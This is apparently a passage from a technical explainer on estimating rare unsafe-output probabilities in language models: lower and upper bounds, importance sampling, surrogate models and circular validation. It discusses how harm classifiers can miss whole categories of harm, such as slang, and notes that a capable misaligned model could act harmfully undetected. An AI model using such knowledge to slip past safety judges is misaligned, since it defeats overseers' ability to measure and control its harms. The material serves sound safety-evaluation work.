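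For each score, they generated about 400 million tokens with this method and a similar number by direct sampling from TinyStories-8M. The 4.2 million direct texts provide a check on the results for moderately rare events. They should contain about 42 hits at a probability of $10^{-5}$, but probably none at $10^{-7}$. For rarer events, the researchers checked the width of their confidence intervals and how much the estimates changed between half of each run and the full run. Some of the tail estimates changed by almost their full value, and the researchers conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. Both checks measure consistency, so a chain could pass them without ever reaching one kind of rare text.

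Yang and colleagues later ran the method on their token events and found no hits for those with probabilities below about $10^{-5}$. They had given it 1.38 times the computing time of an Iterative Unalignment estimate with 128 draws, including training. They attribute the failure to the small changes at each step, which make it hard to reach isolated groups of unsafe texts. This problem was harder than reading difficulty, where almost any change moves the score a little. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* itself warns that events of this kind need a smoother score as a guide.

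A Markov chain estimate is also weaker evidence against a surrogate than an unbiased estimate. It approaches the true probability only as the chain gets longer, so in a finite run it can be too high on average. The tester therefore can't use the rule that divides an estimate by 20.

### An exact lower bound

The methods above estimate $P(E)$ from random samples. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead adds up the probabilities of the unsafe texts it finds. The method treats the possible continuations as a tree, in which each branch adds a token, and expands only part of it. Whenever the judge marks a partial text unsafe, the method adds that text's probability to a running total and stops expanding that branch.

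Suppose the first three tokens of a branch have probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.002, and the third completes a forbidden word. Every continuation of this branch contains the word, so the branch adds $4\times10^{-7}$ to the total. No text belongs to two branches, so nothing is counted twice. The total is therefore a lower bound on $P(E)$, and it can only rise as the search continues. The search uses the model's activations to decide which branches to expand first. If this guidance is poor, the bound will be lower than it could have been, but still valid.

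The method requires that a text stay unsafe once the judge has marked its beginning unsafe. A list of forbidden words and the three-component rule in the running example both satisfy this condition. A judge that reads the whole answer may not, because a later sentence can change its verdict. With such a judge, the tester could count only complete texts, but each would add very little probability. A 50-token text whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a probability of about $9\times10^{-16}$, so reaching $10^{-8}$ would take more than 11 million such texts.

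Nazeri and colleagues tested four harmful requests, allowing 1,000 generated tokens for each bound. At least three of the tests used forbidden words as the judge. The sampler used top-$K$ truncation, which keeps only the $K$ most likely tokens at each step. These are the results at temperature 1:

| Model and request | Lower bound, $K=10$ | Lower bound, $K=20$ | Would it refute $S(E)=10^{-8}$? |
|---|---|---|---|
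| Phi-4 | $2.27\times10^{-14}$ | $3.05\times10^{-14}$ | No |
| Llama 3.2 3B, first request | $4.25\times10^{-7}$ | $4.08\times10^{-7}$ | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 3B, second request | $7.91\times10^{-10}$ | $4.31\times10^{-8}$ | Only for $K=20$ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, third request | $1.81\times10^{-8}$ | $1.76\times10^{-8}$ | Yes |

For the first request to Llama 3.2 3B, direct sampling with the same number of tokens found no unsafe text, which showed only that $P(E)$ was below 0.052, with 95% confidence. That bound corresponds to only about 70 continuations, so direct sampling looks worse here than it would in a serious test. But even the 100,000 draws in the running example would miss an event with a probability of $4.25\times10^{-7}$ about 96% of the time.

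The lower bound applies only to the decoding settings used to compute it. At temperature 0.2, the bound for this request with $K=10$ falls to $3.76\times10^{-19}$. Truncation also affects the bound, because the sampler rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens to sum to one, which makes each of them more likely. If the ten most likely tokens hold 90% of the original probability at each of 20 steps, a branch is about eight times as likely with truncation, so a bound of $4.25\times10^{-7}$ would fall to about $5\times10^{-8}$ without it. If the surrogate imitates the untruncated model, a tester can avoid this problem by expanding only the most likely tokens but multiplying their original probabilities.

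### Applying the bound to the running example

The tester in the running example could search for branches that name all three components. If the search finds branches with a total probability of $4\times10^{-8}$ under the same decoding settings, the surrogate's estimate of $10^{-8}$ is too low by at least a factor of four. This conclusion requires no confidence level or assumption about coverage. The forced openings described earlier also give a lower bound, but they rely on samples to estimate how often each opening leads to an unsafe text.

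If the search finds only $2\times10^{-9}$, the result neither contradicts nor confirms the surrogate's estimate. The true probability could be $2\times10^{-9}$, $10^{-8}$ or $10^{-5}$, depending on how much the search missed. For Phi-4, the search shows only that the probability is at least $2.27\times10^{-14}$, and the true value could be many orders of magnitude higher.

The unsafe branches can still test the surrogate when their total probability is too small to refute $S(E)$. A hidden Markov surrogate can compute a probability for each branch, which the tester can compare with the language model's. If the surrogate gives the branches a total of $10^{-13}$ instead of $2\times10^{-9}$, it underestimates these texts 20,000-fold, and its overall estimate can be right only if it overestimates other unsafe texts by enough to compensate.

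### Why a tight upper bound is harder to get

A tester can get a lower bound by finding some unsafe texts, but an upper bound requires showing that almost everything else is safe. With a partly expanded tree, the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the texts known to be safe. Showing that $P(E)$ is at most $10^{-7}$ therefore requires identifying safe texts whose probabilities add up to at least 99.99999%.

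An upper bound is harder to compute than a lower bound because the tester generally has to follow safe branches to the end. Once a text contains a forbidden word, it stays unsafe however it continues, but a text that has been harmless so far can still become unsafe. If typical 50-token texts have probabilities near $9\times10^{-16}$, covering almost all of the output takes about $10^{15}$ texts. Short, predictable refusals would help, but even a single refusal with a probability of 99% would leave an upper bound of 1% on the probability of unsafe output.

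Direct sampling can give an upper bound on $P(E)$, but showing with 95% confidence that $P(E)$ is at most $10^{-7}$ takes about 30 million draws in which $E$ never occurs. Even for GPT-2 Small, drawing that many samples would take eight days on one graphics processor.

Importance sampling doesn't remove the need for many direct draws. A tester could draw half the texts from the language model and half from an unsafe proposal, then weight each text by its probability under the language model divided by its probability under the equal mixture of the two. No weight could then exceed 2, which prevents the huge weights that make an estimate unreliable. But if the unsafe proposal misses a route, only the $n/2$ texts from the language model can reveal it. If none of them does, the route's probability could still be as high as about $6/n$, twice the limit from $n$ direct draws.

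For some simple events, the tester can get a tighter upper bound from the probability of a broader event that includes the target, such as the pairs of components in the running example. When a neural network judges whether an output is harmful, there is usually no broader event that is both rare and easy to measure.

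## When does a validation become circular?

Testers usually can't get a tight upper bound on $P(E)$, so their case for a surrogate rests mainly on agreement between $S(E)$ and other estimates. A validation is circular when it relies on the assumption it is meant to test, so that the surrogate would pass even if it were wrong. Agreement found this way is little evidence for the surrogate.

Circularity is a matter of degree. A tester can estimate it roughly by comparing the chance that the check passes if the surrogate is accurate with the chance that it passes if $S(E)$ is, say, a thousand times too low. If these chances are 95% and 5%, a pass multiplies the odds of accuracy over that error by 19. If they are 95% and 94%, a pass raises those odds by only about 1%, however close the agreement looks.

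### Testing on the fitting data

Suppose an event has a true probability of $10^{-7}$, and the 10 million texts used to fit the surrogate contain three instances instead of the expected one. (The chance of at least three is about 8%.) A surrogate flexible enough to reproduce this frequency gives the event a probability of $3\times10^{-7}$. If the tester then counts instances in the same texts, the reference is also $3\times10^{-7}$, so the two figures match even though both are three times too high.

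Fresh texts solve this problem, but they probably won't contain the rare event either. The tester should also withhold whole families of events from every decision about the surrogate, such as the number of hidden states or the smoothing constant. Parulekar and Liu similarly developed their estimator on four of the eight prompt distributions, fixed the method, and then tested it on the other four. This guards against tuning to particular kinds of prompt, but it doesn't test other kinds of event, because all eight distributions were used with the same small models and single-token targets.

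The tester can reproduce the target event's absence from the fitting texts by fitting a second surrogate to less data. An event with a probability of $10^{-8}$ has an expected count of 0.1 in 10 million texts, and so does an event with a probability of $10^{-5}$ in 10,000 texts. The tester can therefore fit the second surrogate to 10,000 texts and check it on events with probabilities near $10^{-5}$, most of which will be absent from those texts. This test probably exaggerates the full surrogate's error, because the smaller sample also makes the surrogate worse at ordinary text. Deleting the withheld events from the fitting texts instead would be a mistake, because the surrogate would then imitate a language model that gives them zero probability.

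### Tuning on the known answers

A tester scores a surrogate against known probabilities. The validation can become circular if the tester also uses those probabilities to adjust the estimates, as Wu and Hilton do with their fitted transformation.

Choosing among several versions of a surrogate can have the same effect, but it is harder to notice. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions with different settings, and their base-10 log errors on one event vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1, or a factor of ten. The version closest to the reference will typically be within about 10% of it. If errors on different events are unrelated, that same version will typically be wrong by a factor of about five on the next event.

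Tuning is legitimate if the final test uses different events. Parulekar and Liu compared settings for their estimator in tuning runs, where a Gaussian distribution gave a median loss 5.12 times that of the heavier-tailed distribution they adopted. Angell and colleagues separated tuning from testing less, because their final test included the requests they had used to choose their proposal's settings. With only three settings to choose, the overlap probably made little difference, but leaving about 31 requests out of the final test would have removed the doubt.

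The tester can guard against hidden tuning by recording the predictions before computing any reference. The record should include the exact version of the surrogate, its estimate for each test event, the scoring rule and the rule for excluding events. Anyone can then check whether any of these changed after the answers were known. But recording predictions in advance doesn't make an easy test harder, and a surrogate revised after the test needs to be tested again on new events.

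### Using the surrogate to guide the search

A hidden Markov surrogate can do more than compute $S(E)$. For events that it can handle exactly, the backward pass also makes it possible to generate texts from the surrogate that all belong to $E$, each with probability $S(y)/S(E)$. This looks like an excellent proposal distribution for importance sampling, because every draw is unsafe. With $R(y)=S(y)/S(E)$, the importance-sampling estimate from $n$ draws is

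$$\hat P=S(E)\times\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(y_i)}{S(y_i)}.$$

The estimate is therefore $S(E)$ multiplied by a ratio averaged over texts that the surrogate generates. If the two models assign the same probabilities to those texts, the estimate equals $S(E)$, regardless of how the language model behaves on other texts.

Suppose a language model can give dangerous instructions either directly or inside a story. The surrogate is accurate for direct instructions but greatly underestimates the probability of the stories. Within each group, it gets the relative probabilities of the texts right.

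| | Direct instructions | Instructions in a story | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model probability | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $1.001\times10^{-6}$ |
| Surrogate probability | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-15}$ | about $10^{-9}$ |
| Chance per draw from the proposal | 99.9999% | $10^{-6}$ | 100% |
| Importance weight | about $10^{-9}$ | about 1 | |

The surrogate's estimate is about 1,000 times too low. If the tester draws 1,000 texts from the proposal, the chance that none is a story is $(1-10^{-6})^{1000}$, or about 0.999. In that case every weight is about $10^{-9}$, so the tester's estimate is also about $10^{-9}$ and appears to confirm the surrogate.

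The estimator is still unbiased, because about one run in 1,000 includes a story with a weight of 1, which raises the estimate to about $10^{-3}$, roughly 1,000 times too high. But a tester who does five runs has a 99.5% chance of getting five nearly identical estimates that are all 1,000 times too low.

This check is almost completely circular, because it always passes if the surrogate is right and passes 99.9% of the time if the surrogate is wrong in this way. Ordinary sampling would be a better test. Three million draws from the language model would have about a 95% chance of including at least one story. The same number of draws from the proposal would have no better chance, because the proposal doesn't make stories more common.

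### Why the weights look healthy

A cautious tester might look for trouble in the spread of the importance weights. A common measure is the effective sample size, which, as a share of the $m$ unsafe texts in the sample, is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{m\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of the $i$-th unsafe text. The ratio is 1 when all the weights are equal and close to $1/m$ when one text dominates. In a typical run of the example, it is 1, the best possible value. With an unlimited number of draws, it would approach $1/(1+\chi^2_E)$, with the same chi-square divergence over unsafe texts as in the formula for the standard error. Here that divergence is about a million, so the true ratio is about one in a million.

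Yang and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a small artificial distribution in which the proposal concentrates on one side of the event. Most batches contained nothing from the other side, so the chi-square divergence estimated from them was far below its true value. The divergence depends on squared weights, and the largest weights belong to texts the proposal rarely draws, so the estimate is least reliable when coverage is worst. Yang and colleagues also warn that a high effective sample size doesn't prove good coverage, because the true divergence can be arbitrarily large when the samples miss some routes to the event. They use the effective sample size only as rough feedback during training.

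In the same demonstration, batches gave much better estimates of the reverse KL divergence, which averages the log ratio over the proposal's own texts. This doesn't help the tester in the two-part example, because computing the divergence requires $P(E)$. The true value is about 6.9 nats, a clear warning, but if the tester substitutes the importance-sampling estimate of $10^{-9}$ for $P(E)$, the result is about zero.

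Real proposals also fail by concentrating on too few texts. When Yang and colleagues trained a proposal with too weak a penalty, it produced mostly the texts the search signal favoured most, and its estimates fell far below the reference probabilities. In another experiment, they trained a proposal to make the token "connect" common, then used it for broader events that other tokens could also satisfy. The error grew as they added alternative tokens, which the proposal had not been trained to produce.

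Diagnostics for Markov chain methods have a similar weakness. The Gelman-Rubin statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain, and a value near 1 suggests that the chains have converged to the same distribution. The method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* failed to find Yang and colleagues' rarer tokens, and they noted that chains can fail this way and still pass the usual threshold of 1.1. The statistic only compares the chains with one another, so it can stay near 1 when they all miss the same texts.

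### What a guided search can establish

A surrogate can still legitimately guide a search for unsafe texts. The importance weights use the language model's own probabilities, so the texts the search finds count towards a lower bound on $P(E)$, and a high estimate can refute a low $S(E)$. But the search can't show that no other unsafe texts exist.

To look for what the surrogate misses, the tester needs a proposal built without it, for example by steering the language model's activations or retraining its weights. Suppose such a proposal produces direct instructions in 30% of draws and stories in another 30%. With 1,000 draws, the estimate would be about $10^{-6}$ with a relative standard error of about 5%, which would expose the surrogate's thousandfold error. The tester could also use an equal mixture of the two proposals, so that only one of them has to cover each unsafe route well.

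Proposals built in different ways can still miss the same kinds of answers. Angell and colleagues steer models along a direction associated with refusing requests, so their proposals may be good at finding answers in which the model simply complies, but worse at finding answers that begin as refusals and then give the instructions anyway. A surrogate fitted to ordinary refusals could also miss those answers.

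### Estimators that share an assumption

Two hidden Markov surrogates, one with 1,024 states and one with 4,096, may agree because they share errors, even if neither is accurate. If a tester fits both to the same texts, any chance variation in those texts affects both. Both also rely on the hidden Markov model's independence assumption.

Suppose the shared causes contribute an error with a standard deviation of 1 on the $\log_{10}$ scale, and each surrogate's own error has a standard deviation of 0.2. The two estimates will be within a factor of two of each other about 70% of the time, but each will be wrong by more than a factor of ten about a third of the time.

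Estimators that look quite different can share an assumption. Parulekar and Liu designed GA-AMLS to avoid the independence assumption in Quadratic Logit Decomposition, but they acknowledge that the adjusted activation coordinates are also independent in the distribution GA-AMLS samples from. In practice, the two methods tend to make different errors, so their disagreements are informative. But if they agreed on an event with no reference probability, the shared assumption could be the reason.

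Two estimates can also agree by coincidence. For the token "atten", with a reference probability of $1.15\times10^{-5}$, Yang and colleagues report estimates of $7.48\times10^{-6}$ from Iterative Unalignment and $7.40\times10^{-6}$ from the Markov chain method. They differ by only 1%, but both are about 35% too low. Both methods used the same search signal, but chance is a likely explanation for the agreement because the Markov chain estimate rests on only eight or nine hits.

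A validation is more circular when it uses the method's own estimate as the standard. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* compares the relative precision of its Markov chain estimates with that of direct sampling, including at scores so extreme that direct sampling found no texts. At those scores, the comparison needs a stand-in for the true probability. One version uses half the smallest nonzero value from direct sampling, and the other uses the Markov chain method's own estimate, which the researchers call their best guess. The second version shows how much precision the method gains if its estimates are right, but it can't test whether they are right.

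The best remedy for circularity is a reference based on a different mathematical identity, like the first-hit sums that Yang and colleagues used to check importance sampling. These sums don't depend on the proposal, so its poor coverage can't affect them. But such references are limited to token events. They also use the same language model probabilities as the estimate being checked, so an error in the temperature setting or prompt handling could affect both equally.

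### One judge for every step

Angell and colleagues count an answer as harmful if a classifier gives it at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25. They also used the classifier's verdicts to choose the proposal's settings and to identify harmful answers in both the weighted and the direct draws. Agreement between the two estimates therefore supports the sampling method, but the estimates would agree just as well if the classifier missed a whole category of harm. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and that a capable misaligned model could behave harmfully without being detected.

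Suppose a model gives harmful answers with a probability of $10^{-6}$, but the judge misses 99% of them because they use unfamiliar slang. The probability of a harmful answer that the judge flags is then $10^{-8}$. A surrogate, an importance-sampling estimate and an enormous direct sample that all use this judge could agree on $10^{-8}$, and the estimate of harm would still be a hundred times too low.

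The same problem can arise earlier if the tester trains a small classifier to imitate the judge so that the surrogate can compute $S(E)$ exactly. If that classifier also guides the search, the search may never find unsafe texts that only the original judge would recognise.

A tester can reduce this risk by defining the event based on the harm before choosing a search signal, as Yang and colleagues recommend. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, a single readability score both defines the rare texts and guides the search. The paper caps this score at 15, mainly because the scale normally runs from 1 to 14, but it also reports that the cap helped the Markov chains move. The cap is harmless for a readability score, but changing the definition of a safety event to suit the estimator could remove the hardest cases from the test.

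A second judge can help if it labels every draw from the unsafe proposal. If it labels only the texts that the first judge flagged, it can find false alarms but not missed harm. In the slang example, a second judge that labels slang correctly would correct the estimate if the proposal produces enough slang. The proposal may produce too little, because the first judge's verdicts shaped it. Two language models used as judges may also have similar gaps in their training.

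People can check a small sample of the flagged texts, which they should pick with probability proportional to the texts' importance weights so that the sample reflects the language model's output and not the proposal's. If they find 40 of 100 texts harmless, false alarms account for about 40% of the estimated probability.

### Planting an event

The tester can also plant errors to measure how often the whole checking procedure misses them. One person modifies the language model's sampler so that, with a probability of $10^{-6}$, it outputs a text from a secret list of unsafe texts that the original model would almost never produce. A second person, who hasn't seen the list, then applies the usual checks to the modified model. The case for this test is based on reasoning rather than published results.

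The probability of the planted event is known because someone chose it. If the checks find all 10 different planted events in a test, the tester can be 95% confident that the checks would find at least 74% of similar ones. Some trials should contain no planted event, to show how often the checks raise false alarms.

If the planted event is even rarer, the fitting texts may contain no evidence of it. At a probability of $10^{-8}$, there is a 90% chance that no planted text appears among 10 million fitting texts. In that case, the original model could equally have produced the same texts, so a surrogate fitted to them would give the same $S(E)$ whether or not the plant exists. That estimate can't be right for both models. Only a check that uses more information about the language model could distinguish them.

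The way the tester plants the event also matters. A plant in the sampler is outside the language model's weights, so a proposal made by steering or retraining the original model wouldn't be expected to favor it. Fine-tuning the model to produce a particular text avoids this problem, and the tester can still compute the text's exact probability from its token probabilities. But fine-tuning may leave a clearer trace in the model than a natural failure does, so checks that find every planted event could still miss unplanted unsafe outputs.
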